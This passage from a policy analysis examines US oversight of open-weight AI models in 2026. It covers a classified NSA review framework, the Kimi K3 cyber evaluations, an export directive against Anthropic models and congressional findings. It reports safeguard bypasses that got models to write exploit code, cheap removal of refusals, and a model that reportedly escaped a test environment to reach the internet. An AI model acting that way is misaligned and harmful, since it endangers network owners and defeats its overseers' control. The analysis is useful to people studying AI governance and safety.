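Chinese open-weight models are almost certainly exempt too. Ramkumar also wrote that only makers of closed American models would have to submit them, which excludes Chinese models whether or not their weights are public. SmarterX, an AI education company, cites a Bloomberg report that Chinese open-weight models also appear to be exempt. The Journal probably chose its wording because American developers were the ones who stood to gain from an exemption.

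Chinese developers had little reason to cooperate in any case. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist at Monument Advocacy, said the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for models such as Kimi K3. The framework depends on companies that want the US government's favor. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) noted that submitting a model to an American signals intelligence agency could also raise security concerns in a foreign developer's home country.

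The exemption does not protect Chinese models from other measures. Axios listed several that the administration had considered:

- An executive order would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches.
- The Commerce Department could put developers on the Entity List, which would in effect cut off American access to them without a license.
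- The NSA and the Office of the National Cyber Director could publish an advisory discouraging the use of Chinese models.

These measures would mostly affect American businesses that use the models. They would do little about a criminal abroad who already has a copy of the weights.

The exemption therefore makes the most difference for American open-weight models. The government has to wait for Chinese developers to publish in any case, but it can easily approach Nvidia, Meta and Amazon, which might well agree to a review before they publish. Testing before publication, the second of NTIA's eight elements, was most practical for their models.

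### Possible reasons for the exemption

According to Tech Brew, the White House has not explained why it left out open models. Tech Brew suggested that a review would have little effect because anyone can download the weights and remove the safeguards. That would be a good objection to a review of safeguards, but the order calls for benchmarks of cyber capability, and a model's ability to break into computers matters more when users can remove its refusals. A review just before publication would also give the government its last chance to ask for changes.

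Officials may also have exempted open models because these models are not yet good enough to need review, though that would not fully explain the exemption. Dahlkamp and colleagues noted that open models did not offer the same advanced capabilities as the top American models. But a capability threshold would leave out weaker models anyway, so the exemption makes a difference only for open models strong enough to cross it.

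Kimi K3.1 Pro performed comparably to Anthropic's Mythos 5 in UK AISI's tests, so hacking ability close to the kind that had alarmed Washington in the spring was available for download within the year. If an American company had built Kimi K3.1 Pro, it would not have been asked under the framework as reported to show the model to the government before releasing it.

Competition is a more convincing explanation. Nolan wrote that the exclusion could help companies catch up with the leaders because they would face fewer regulatory obstacles. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of competition from Chinese AI models". This fits the White House's case for open models in the Action Plan.

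Nvidia, which publishes open models and sells the chips to run them, also had access to the people involved. Mitchell reported that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in the week before the framework meetings. Nvidia staff then took part in those meetings, where participants discussed open models, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). This does not show that Nvidia brought about the exemption, since Trump's advisers had favored open models for at least a year.

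Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, told Axios that the policy's treatment of open models could boost Chinese open-source companies. The effect is probably modest if the only burden on closed American models is a month's delay. It could be larger if reviews often lead to changes or longer delays, but nobody outside the process can tell how often that happens.

### Secrecy since August

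The White House has not published the framework. According to Mitchell, its defenders said this was for national security and because the document is still evolving. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute replied that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none "to hide how the program works".

Chilson's distinction is a good one. Developers could tune their models to published test questions, and the questions might help attackers. Publishing which kinds of models the framework covers, which offices review them, and what happens after a bad result would not create those risks. Trump's order classifies only the benchmarking process. It doesn't require the administration to publish the rest or prevent it from doing so.

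In September, more than 25 organizations from the political left and right wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy entrenches the largest AI companies while others have to guess at the rules (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). Smaller and open-source developers had generally not been part of the August discussions.

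Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had already asked four federal offices for the text under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7. It sued on September 1, as it explained in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). It also asked for the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the program. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argued that the matter was urgent because new models were already going through the reviews.

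The suit quickly led the White House science office to release 132 pages, nearly all of them redacted, according to Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The pages did show that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, were among those discussing the framework. Protect Democracy said it would keep pressing for the framework itself and expected to agree on a schedule for further releases.

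CBS News (2026) reported on September 10 that the framework was still unpublished. On October 9, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) noted that the order provided no public definition of a covered frontier model. The framework appears to have remained unpublished as of early December, and no change to the exemption has been confirmed, though officials may have revised the text without announcing it.

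Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists objected that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no outside expert can catch an error. It proposed that research centers that work for the government under long-term contracts, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centers have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. Officials could adopt the proposal without revealing any test questions, though the checks would take some time and money.

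### CAISI's freedom to publish

As the NSA began classified testing, it became less certain that CAISI could publish its own results. The reports behind Senator Budd's late-June letter suggested that officials had told the center to stop publishing. If they did, the instruction was not a complete ban at that point, because CAISI published its evaluation of GLM-5.2 in July and the assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI on July 23.

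Both were evaluations of Chinese open-weight models, so the instruction may have applied only to American ones. The administration already had a reason to treat Chinese models differently, because it had told CAISI in the Action Plan, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), to publish evaluations of them "as appropriate", though only on censorship and Communist Party talking points. The reports may also have overstated the instruction, or officials may have relented after Budd's letter. The public evidence does not show which of these happened.

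By November, however, CAISI had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press. Most likely, it could still publish at least some work in July and stopped over the following months. Its superiors could have ordered it to stop, but the departure of its director and other staff could also explain the change. Either way, the public lost the government's main series of measurements of open-weight models. The NSA's benchmarks don't replace that series, because officials may share the results with developers and researchers "as appropriate" but have no duty to share them with anyone else.

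### The order compared with NTIA's design

| Feature | NTIA's proposal (2024) | June order and August framework |
|---|---|---|
| Models to test | Certain open models before publication, and leading closed models | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities |
| Risks to measure | A portfolio that includes biological, chemical, cyber and social risks | Advanced cyber capabilities |
| Who decides | Not assigned | The director of the NSA |
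| Threshold | One for each indicator, chosen in advance | One classified threshold |
| What follows when a model crosses it | Officials consider restricting models or reducing the risk in other ways | The developer may give the government up to 30 days' access |
| Results | Public as far as possible | Shared with developers and researchers "as appropriate" |

The order improves on NTIA's proposal in some ways. It named an official who must decide and gave the agencies a deadline, both of which NTIA had left out. Its threshold also depends on what a model can do. The law firm Jenner & Block, in *New AI Executive Order*, contrasted this with earlier federal thresholds based on amounts of computation, which NTIA had warned would go out of date.

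But the NSA's threshold determines which developers the government invites to a review, whereas NTIA wanted officials to reconsider their policy on open weights once an indicator crossed a threshold. Under the framework as reported, an open model could far exceed the NSA's threshold without triggering any response.

The requirement that a covered model be "state-of-the-art" creates a further difficulty because the state of the art keeps moving. Suppose a closed model qualifies for review this year because it is among the best at hacking. Six months later, an open model reaches the same level, but by then newer closed models are better. Even if officials dropped the exemption, the open model might not count as state-of-the-art, although more people could misuse it than could misuse the closed one. NTIA's worked example avoided this problem by using fixed scales. The NSA's classified threshold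 may also be fixed, but the reported definition still requires a model to be state-of-the-art as well.

The order's focus on cyber capabilities also leaves out other risks. Being able to guide an amateur through making a pathogen would not make a model a covered frontier model. Cyber was a sensible place to start in 2026, given what Mythos could do, and CAISI's agreements allow it to test for other dangers. But the government's only formal threshold does not apply to the biological and chemical risks in NTIA's worked example.

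### Closed models as an early warning

A defender of the exemption could use NTIA's argument about the lag to reply that the government does not need to test open models before publication if tests of the best closed models show what open ones will be able to do some months later.

The reply is persuasive. The lag estimates in the previous section range from about three to eight months. If the government gets a closed model 30 days before its release, it may have roughly four to nine months before an open model catches up, and longer if trusted partners use the closed model first. The NSA could also run the same classified benchmarks on each new open model once the weights are public, which would give it a consistent record of the lag in hacking ability, based on questions that no developer has seen. It may already be doing this in secret.

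However, neither the order nor any account of the framework gives an agency the job of forecasting open models from closed ones, and NTIA's argument depended on someone doing that. The NSA has to determine whether a particular closed model crosses the threshold, which it can do without estimating when an open model will follow.

Early warning also cannot replace a test of the model itself. Officials might learn from a forecast that some open model will probably reach a given level by spring, but not which one, or whether a particular release will be unusually strong at cyberattacks for its general ability, as GLM-5.2 was. An American developer that tested its model with the government before publication could still delay the release, filter the training data or warn the makers of vulnerable software. NTIA had recommended both kinds of testing.

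A warning is useful only if someone can act on it, and there are ways to act other than restricting open weights. Trump's order does more to support these than its exemption for open-weight models might suggest. It directed CISA to speed up the defense of civilian federal systems and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. It also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse, later called Gold Eagle, where companies and agencies would coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. These measures protect against attackers whether they use open or closed models, and they match the part of NTIA's eighth element that concerned remedies other than restriction.

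The plan for the clearinghouse soon became less ambitious. In an August 14 fact sheet, CISA described it as a layer that sorts and deduplicates reports of flaws before passing them to an existing system, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). This may still save defenders time. But if the NSA's tests showed that a downloadable model would soon be able to attack common hospital software, no published rule would require the NSA to alert the hospitals or the clearinghouse.

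## The government's response to Kimi K3 in July 2026

Moonshot AI opened its new model, Kimi K3, to users on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. CAISI and UK AISI released a joint assessment of the model's hacking ability on July 23. Unusually for a Chinese open-weight model, the official test came out before the weights. That week, officials accused Moonshot of stealing American technology, but the test findings do not appear to have led to any public measure. In June, by contrast, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two closed models offline three days after their release.

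### The weights and the license

Moonshot published the weights on July 27 (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the files take up 1.56 terabytes. Seven companies were already selling access to it through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many AI models.

Moonshot AI wrote its own license for Kimi K3. Anyone may use, modify, redistribute or sell the model, but a company that sells access to it needs a separate agreement if its revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months. Very large products must display the model's name. Neither condition applies to a company that uses the model only internally. The only condition that addresses misuse requires users to obey applicable laws, which will not deter people who already intend to break them.

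Moonshot offered the model as a service before releasing the weights, as the US AI Safety Institute had suggested in its draft guidelines on misuse. Outside testers had eleven days with the model before anyone could copy it, which is when NTIA's second element, testing before publication, is supposed to happen. But the US government had no evident way to make Moonshot delay or change the release, so early results were mainly useful for helping everyone else prepare.

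### What the testers measured

UK AISI and CAISI ran two main tests. One was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University that uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Testers give the model a flaw and record how far it gets toward writing working code that exploits it. Crashing the software is an early milestone. Later, the model must read and change memory that should be out of reach. The final stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take control of the target.

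The other test used the simulated company network on which UK AISI had already tested GLM-5.2. The model starts with access to the network and tries to complete 32 steps, from scouting the network and stealing passwords to extracting data. TechInformed notes that the later steps take longer and require more specialist knowledge, so a model that stops halfway through the steps has probably done less than half the work.

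The exact ExploitBench scores in the table come from *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The agencies did not name the leading American models.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% on average |
| Tasks that reached arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
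| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | Not given | 6 and 7 for the best two |

Kimi K3 was therefore better at hacking than GLM-5.2, the previous leader among open-weight models, but far worse than the best closed models. The single complete run is more worrying than the averages. The agencies concluded that Kimi K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own if someone first got it into the network and directed it to attack.

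One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If the rate is 10%, an attacker who makes ten attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. The attempts would also be fairly cheap, since the 100 million tokens the testers allowed for each would cost between $300 and $1,500 at the prices Willison listed. However, a real network would be harder to attack than the simulated one, which had no defenders, did not penalize actions that would set off alarms, and contained a route that its designers had deliberately included.

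The agencies also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or attack the network. This finding mattered less once the weights were released, because people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, as NIST had noted about GLM-5.2.

The testers ran the American models with the companies' system-level safeguards turned off, to measure the most the models could do. A member of the public who asked the same models for an exploit would run into those safeguards. For that person, the gap between Kimi K3 and the American models would be smaller than the table suggests, and Kimi K3 might be more useful on some tasks.

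NTIA had asked how much a published model adds to the help people can already get. This marginal risk is hard to estimate from the results because the agencies did not report how the American models performed with safeguards on. The comparison with GLM-5.2 comes closer to answering NTIA's question, since anyone could already download that model. Kimi K3 scored eight percentage points higher than GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench and completed six more steps of the network attack.

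### Whether the tests understated the model

The agencies called their assessment preliminary. They ran only some of their cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. They based the model's overall cyber score on ExploitBench alone, so the score had a wider margin of error than those of the other models.

The results may also be slightly too low, which UK AISI thought was true of its earlier results for open models. An attacker with the weights could improve the model's performance by fine-tuning it on hacking tasks or building better tools around it. The limit of 100 million tokens may also have lowered the results. An agent rereads much of its earlier work at every step, and if the testers counted that text each time, far fewer than 100 million tokens were left for new work.

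These objections are reasonable, but a slight underestimate can't explain most of the gap. Kimi K3 never reached arbitrary code execution, while the leading American models did on about half the tasks. The network result is more sensitive to the setup, because Kimi K3 had already shown it could finish.

### Accusations of theft

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the result as proof of an American lead over China. The scores support that claim, but the lead does not protect companies from attackers who use the Chinese model.

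Officials were already arguing over whether to restrict Chinese models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes several attempts from 2025. Officials had considered an executive order, blacklisting and an advisory, and the Commerce Department had circulated draft rules to use its supply-chain powers against Chinese open-source models. Officials who wanted to keep regulation from stifling innovation blocked all of these efforts. By July 2026 some of those officials had left, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, and Kimi K3 gave supporters of restrictions a new argument. David Sacks, by then an outside adviser, wrote that the leading closed labs wanted the government to "eliminate their open-source competition".

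In the week of the assessment, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model, which means training Kimi K3 on Fable's outputs. This accusation let the administration oppose Moonshot while still supporting open models. Kratsios called small-scale, legitimate distillation vital to open innovation and covert industrial-scale distillation unacceptable, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table" in such cases.

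The White House also said Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand, according to *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (Froman and McGuire, 2026). Schwartz reported in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* that the Bureau of Industry and Security was formally investigating Chinese companies' access to such chips, but that talks about putting Moonshot on the Entity List were still preliminary.

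All of this concerned how Moonshot had made the model. Officials could have brought the same charges against a model that was useless for hacking, and sanctions for theft would not make American networks any safer from Kimi K3.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that the alleged distillation could explain why a model with strong general results did poorly at writing exploits. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a rival copying Fable's answers would collect few examples of advanced hacking. If so, the safeguards on closed models also delay hacking ability in the open models that imitate them. This is only a hypothesis, and UK AISI's later results for Moonshot's next model suggest that any such protection did not last long.

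### No restriction and no public warning

Industry mostly opposed restrictions. Twenty-five companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Google, signed an open letter in July against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. Anthropic did not sign, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the company had never advocated a ban. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang said excellent open-source models "should be used". McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought that nobody in Washington was pushing to ban open-weight models in general, and that the concern was with Chinese ones.

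On August 5, Axios described the administration's plans for Chinese open models as "far from resolved". No ban, Entity List designation or public advisory aimed at Kimi K3 appears to have followed by early December. The administration had earlier held off on adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, even though an interagency committee had approved the additions, according to The Next Web's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*.

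The lack of a defensive measure is harder to explain, because a warning would not have angered Beijing or Nvidia very much. The testers had described the likely victims as small organizations with weak defenses, and Trump's June order had already told the cybersecurity agency CISA to help such organizations, including rural hospitals. An advisory on what a downloadable model could now do, and which precautions to take first, would have fit well with that work. CISA may have warned some of them privately. TechInformed pointed readers to guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, but that was separate, general advice for organizations that deploy AI agents, and it does little for organizations attacked by someone else's agent.

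Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick on August 13. He cited the finding on safeguards, as well as reports that Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment that month and reached the open internet. He asked how Commerce planned to prevent similar incidents with future Chinese models, and how it would measure and reduce the risks of open-weight models while CAISI had no permanent director. He asked for answers by September 1, but there seems to be no public reply.

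### The export directive of June 12

Commerce had moved much faster against an American company. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive work. On June 12, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To make sure it complied, Anthropic turned both models off for everyone (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). It later explained that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

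In his letter to Anthropic, Lutnick said the reason was a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce control emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power. Other experts doubted that it applied, because customers use such models remotely and export rules do not control remote access.

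Amazon researchers triggered the order by reporting a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic, every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, an earlier Moonshot model. By NTIA's standard, the behavior in the report added little or no marginal risk. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, and officials may have feared that a worse bypass would follow.

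On June 26, Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, writing that "appropriate safeguards are in place" (Reddie, 2026). Four days later, he told Anthropic that it no longer needed a license to export Mythos 5 or Fable 5 (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. It had also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, quicker warnings about safeguard failures, and computing power for joint research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* treats those commitments as the condition for lifting the controls. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

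No published threshold guided any of these decisions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted that the government had not published the directive, its reasons or its legal basis, and that Commerce had not explained what a company must do to remove the threat. Trump's June 2 order had called for a classified threshold, but the agencies had until August to set it. That threshold was also meant to measure a model's capabilities, whereas the directive responded to a failure of safeguards.

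Officials did not give a standard in their later explanations either. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, it is unclear what standard Fable 5 had failed to meet.

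Anthropic drew a similar lesson, writing that governments have "no agreed-upon standard for when to act" on a newly discovered way around a model's safeguards. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting a scale with four criteria:

- how far the technique takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much work it takes to turn into a real attack
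- how easily others can find it

The first criterion is close to NTIA's idea of marginal risk, and a government could use a scale like this to set its thresholds in advance. But the proposal covers failures of safeguards, so it would be of little use for assessing an open-weight model whose users can remove the safeguards.

A narrow failure of Fable 5's safeguards thus led to a worldwide shutdown, while Kimi K3's failure to refuse led to no public action. One could defend this difference, because the model behind Fable 5 was much more dangerous without its safeguards than Kimi K3 was, so a gap in those safeguards could matter more. But officials did not make that argument in public, and without a threshold nobody can check whether it was their reason.

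### Why Commerce could not recall Kimi K3

An export control bars whoever holds a technology from passing it on. It worked on Anthropic because the company is American, held the weights, and could turn off access. Moonshot is based in Beijing, so a letter from Lutnick would probably not have stopped it, even before it published the weights on July 27. The Biden administration's export rule, which had covered some foreign models, was no longer in force.

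After July 27, there was no single holder of Kimi K3's weights for the government to give orders to. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

Restricting access to computing power is the most plausible way to limit the use of Kimi K3. McGuire noted that the model is too large for an ordinary laptop or desktop and needs advanced data-center chips, almost all of which American firms make. The government could therefore forbid American cloud companies to host it, which would be easier than finding every copy. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* described an outright ban as nearly impossible to enforce because anyone can download the weights. A hosting ban would mostly affect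 law-abiding American customers, since an attacker could use a provider abroad. McGuire preferred to cut Chinese developers off from American computing power, which might slow their next models but would leave Kimi K3 available.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

When Moonshot introduced its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on October 24, it said it had reduced the model's offensive cyber capabilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). This is one of the few precautions that can still work after a model's weights are published, although users may be able to restore some of the lost ability by fine-tuning. No American law required the change, which Moonshot announced as fears about AI-powered hacking were growing.

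Despite the precaution, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 in simulated network attacks, and AISI called it the first open-weight model to reach that level. In June, Commerce had barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and one other model. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, so by this measure anyone could download a comparable model less than five months after the directive. The comparison covers only network attacks, and Kimi K3.1 Pro may still be weaker at writing exploits, where Kimi K3 had lagged furthest behind.

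The British institute published that result on its own. CAISI had stopped publishing its research by November, and no American agency appears to have released a test of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

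## What Congress found and proposed in 2026

While the administration argued over how to treat Chinese models, the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House Select Committee on China investigated which American companies were using them. On November 20, 2026, the committees published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a report that recommends ways to trace these models through American products. NTIA had wanted the government to know how widely people used a model, and the committees began to find out. But they studied models from China, whereas the program NTIA recommended covered open weights from anywhere. The bills that would give monitoring a stronger legal basis had made little progress.

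### How the committees investigated

Andrew Garbarino of New York and John Moolenaar of Michigan, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security and China committees, began a joint investigation in April by writing to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They already knew that both companies used Chinese models. In the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026), they called that choice a threat to critical infrastructure. They added the delivery company DoorDash to the investigation in July.

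All three companies provided documents and briefed committee staff. The committees also received classified briefings, consulted AI developers and security executives, and met behind closed doors with federal agencies and academics. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the committees also asked whether American policy on open-weight models left companies to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones.

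The committees reached five findings:

1. Chinese open-weight models are already in wide use across the American economy, but much of that use is hard to track.
2. Companies choose them because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best models, and no American open-weight model competes on both price and performance.
3. Much of China's apparent progress comes from capabilities extracted from American models, and American firms help supply the training data.
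4. China releases open weights as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on its technology, and its developers have begun to charge for some uses.
5. The risks are growing as the models improve, and ordinary tests may miss differences in how they behave.

The evidence on extraction came largely from other agencies. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes a September 8 advisory in which the NSA, CISA and the FBI assessed that six leading Chinese developers had distilled American models on an industrial scale, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The committees also cited a Forbes report that American data-labeling firms earn about $500 million a year from Chinese laboratories.

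### Widespread use that leaves few traces

Airbnb runs modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 each to run.

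These figures show that companies use the models for real work, but they are weaker evidence of dependence. DoorDash could have met its own $5,000 threshold for all 25 model families by spending $125,000 in total. It told the committees that one model, built into a larger system, might take six months to replace, but that it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. Airbnb told Reuters that its AI "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models", in a statement published in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

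The committees called the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive" and did not allege, at least in the main findings, that any had broken the law. They chose companies they already knew used Chinese models, so the case studies can't show how common such use is. For that, the committees relied on broader figures. Bot Mutiny reported that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading site for open models over the preceding year. Download counts are also a poor measure of use, because all of Airbnb's daily exchanges might come from a handful of downloads.

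Payments are no more informative. Airbnb and DoorDash said they had paid no Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one, so a search for payments to China would have missed both companies. The committees acknowledged that running the models on American servers, as Airbnb does, greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. This setup also means that the developer may never learn who is using its model.

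Anysphere's use of a Chinese model was harder to detect because the model was inside a product with an American name. The company built Composer 2, its main proprietary model, on a base model from Moonshot AI. The public learned of this only after an independent developer identified the base model. The chairmen wrote in their foreword that someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products, whose makers don't have to disclose where it came from.

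### Dependence on China and misuse by anyone

The chairmen compared this to the spread of network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. The House intelligence committee warned about the equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove it. The chairmen wrote that the response to the warning came far too late.

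The comparison helps in thinking about dependence, but DoorDash's answer suggests that a model is often much easier to replace than a cell tower. A company can also keep running a model it has downloaded even if the developer changes the terms for newer versions. The chairmen's best reply is that a company can't replace a model if it doesn't know it has one. They also pointed out that some new Chinese licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing had reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

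But the Huawei comparison is little help in assessing misuse. In September 2026, an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) could build complete cyberattacks on its own. The developer considered it comparable to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. NIST called Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far, which suggests that the government was still testing new Chinese models after publishing its July assessments. For an estimated $4,400, testers reduced the share of requests the model refused from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%.

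The chairmen concluded that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. Their own example shows a lag of five months, only one month shorter, and Epoch AI's estimate the following month was six to seven months. The level of capability is the stronger point, since by September anyone could download a model comparable to the one Anthropic had withheld.

The chairmen also cited public reports about an actual attack, in which someone breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. The attacker reportedly used an open-source hacking tool from China that ran on a DeepSeek model. In 2024, NTIA had been unsure whether hackers would switch to AI models, and at least one apparently had. It is unclear how much the model helped, since a skilled attacker might have succeeded without it.

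The model's country of origin hardly matters in an attack like this, and removing Qwen from Airbnb's servers would not have protected a Korean bank. The committees are right to consider origin when the risk is dependence, censorship or hidden flaws in code. They cited researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects. But for misuse, NTIA's broader scope was right, because a monitoring program confined to Chinese developers would miss Amazon's Ergo and future models from Nvidia or Meta.

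### "Know What Is Running" and the sharing of threats

The committees grouped their 12 recommendations under five headings. The two that come closest to NTIA's program, "Know What Is Running" and "Share Threat Information and Strengthen Defenses", take up about two-thirds of the chapter.

Two proposals address the problem of tracing models. One is a provenance standard, a common way to record where a model came from. The other is an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models behind a product. It borrows from the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components, for which NTIA published minimum requirements in 2021. A complete AI bill of materials would have shown a company buying Cursor that Composer 2 was based on Moonshot AI's model.

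Such lists would mainly supply part of NTIA's fourth element, the portfolio of risks. NTIA had suggested adoption as one of its social indicators, and the government has no good measure of it for open-weight models. The lists would also help with the sixth element, benchmarks and definitions, because NTIA wanted officials to consider the number of people a model affects, among other factors. They would also add some transparency about products, while the first element had sought transparency mostly through audits of models.

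A bill of materials could cover models from every country, since a standard that listed only Chinese components would make little sense. That makes it more useful to NTIA's program than most of what the committees proposed. But some office would have to collect and tally the lists, and criminals will not file them. The lists would measure lawful adoption, which is useful for assessing dependence and for estimating how many systems a newly discovered flaw might affect.

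Two days before the committees published, Reuters reported that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed a narrower version, which would make companies disclose on their websites that they used Chinese models. It was unclear whether the idea had much support. A notice on Airbnb's website might embarrass the company, but it would reveal little about how many systems ran on Qwen or what those systems did.

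Sharing threat information would contribute most to the eighth element, readiness to restrict or mitigate, by supporting remedies other than restriction. If banks, software makers and agencies reported attacks like those in South Korea to one another, other likely victims could prepare. The reports would also be evidence for judging marginal risk. Only records of real incidents can show which models attackers choose and whether they succeed more often, since laboratory tests only establish whether a model can write an attack.

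The committees also recommended that the government systematically evaluate Chinese models, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). This would continue CAISI's work on the first and fifth elements, audits and measurement of the lag. A legal requirement to publish the results would be especially valuable now that CAISI has stopped publishing its research.

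The chairmen proposed barring Chinese-developed models from federal systems and contract work, with a narrow process for waivers, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. These restrictions apply to users, whereas NTIA had in mind the authority to restrict publication. The recommendations described in press accounts include no threshold for a model's capabilities.

### Bills that would give monitoring a legal basis

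The Commerce Department set up CAISI and can reorganize it at will, as the center's renaming and the planned transfer of three officials to the White House show. The bill that the House Science Committee advanced would write the center into law and authorize its funding, but Congress would have to provide the money in a separate law. To bring open-weight models into the center's work, the statute would also have to require CAISI to test them, and preferably to publish the results.

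Committee approval does not ensure that a bill becomes law. In 2024, a Senate committee and a House committee each approved a bill to give the center's predecessor a statutory basis, but neither became law before that Congress ended.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the **Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act** in September 2025. The bill would require developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to take part in a Department of Energy evaluation program before deploying them. Developers who did not comply would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The department would test for dangers such as loss of control and use as a weapon, and would recommend permanent rules to Congress.

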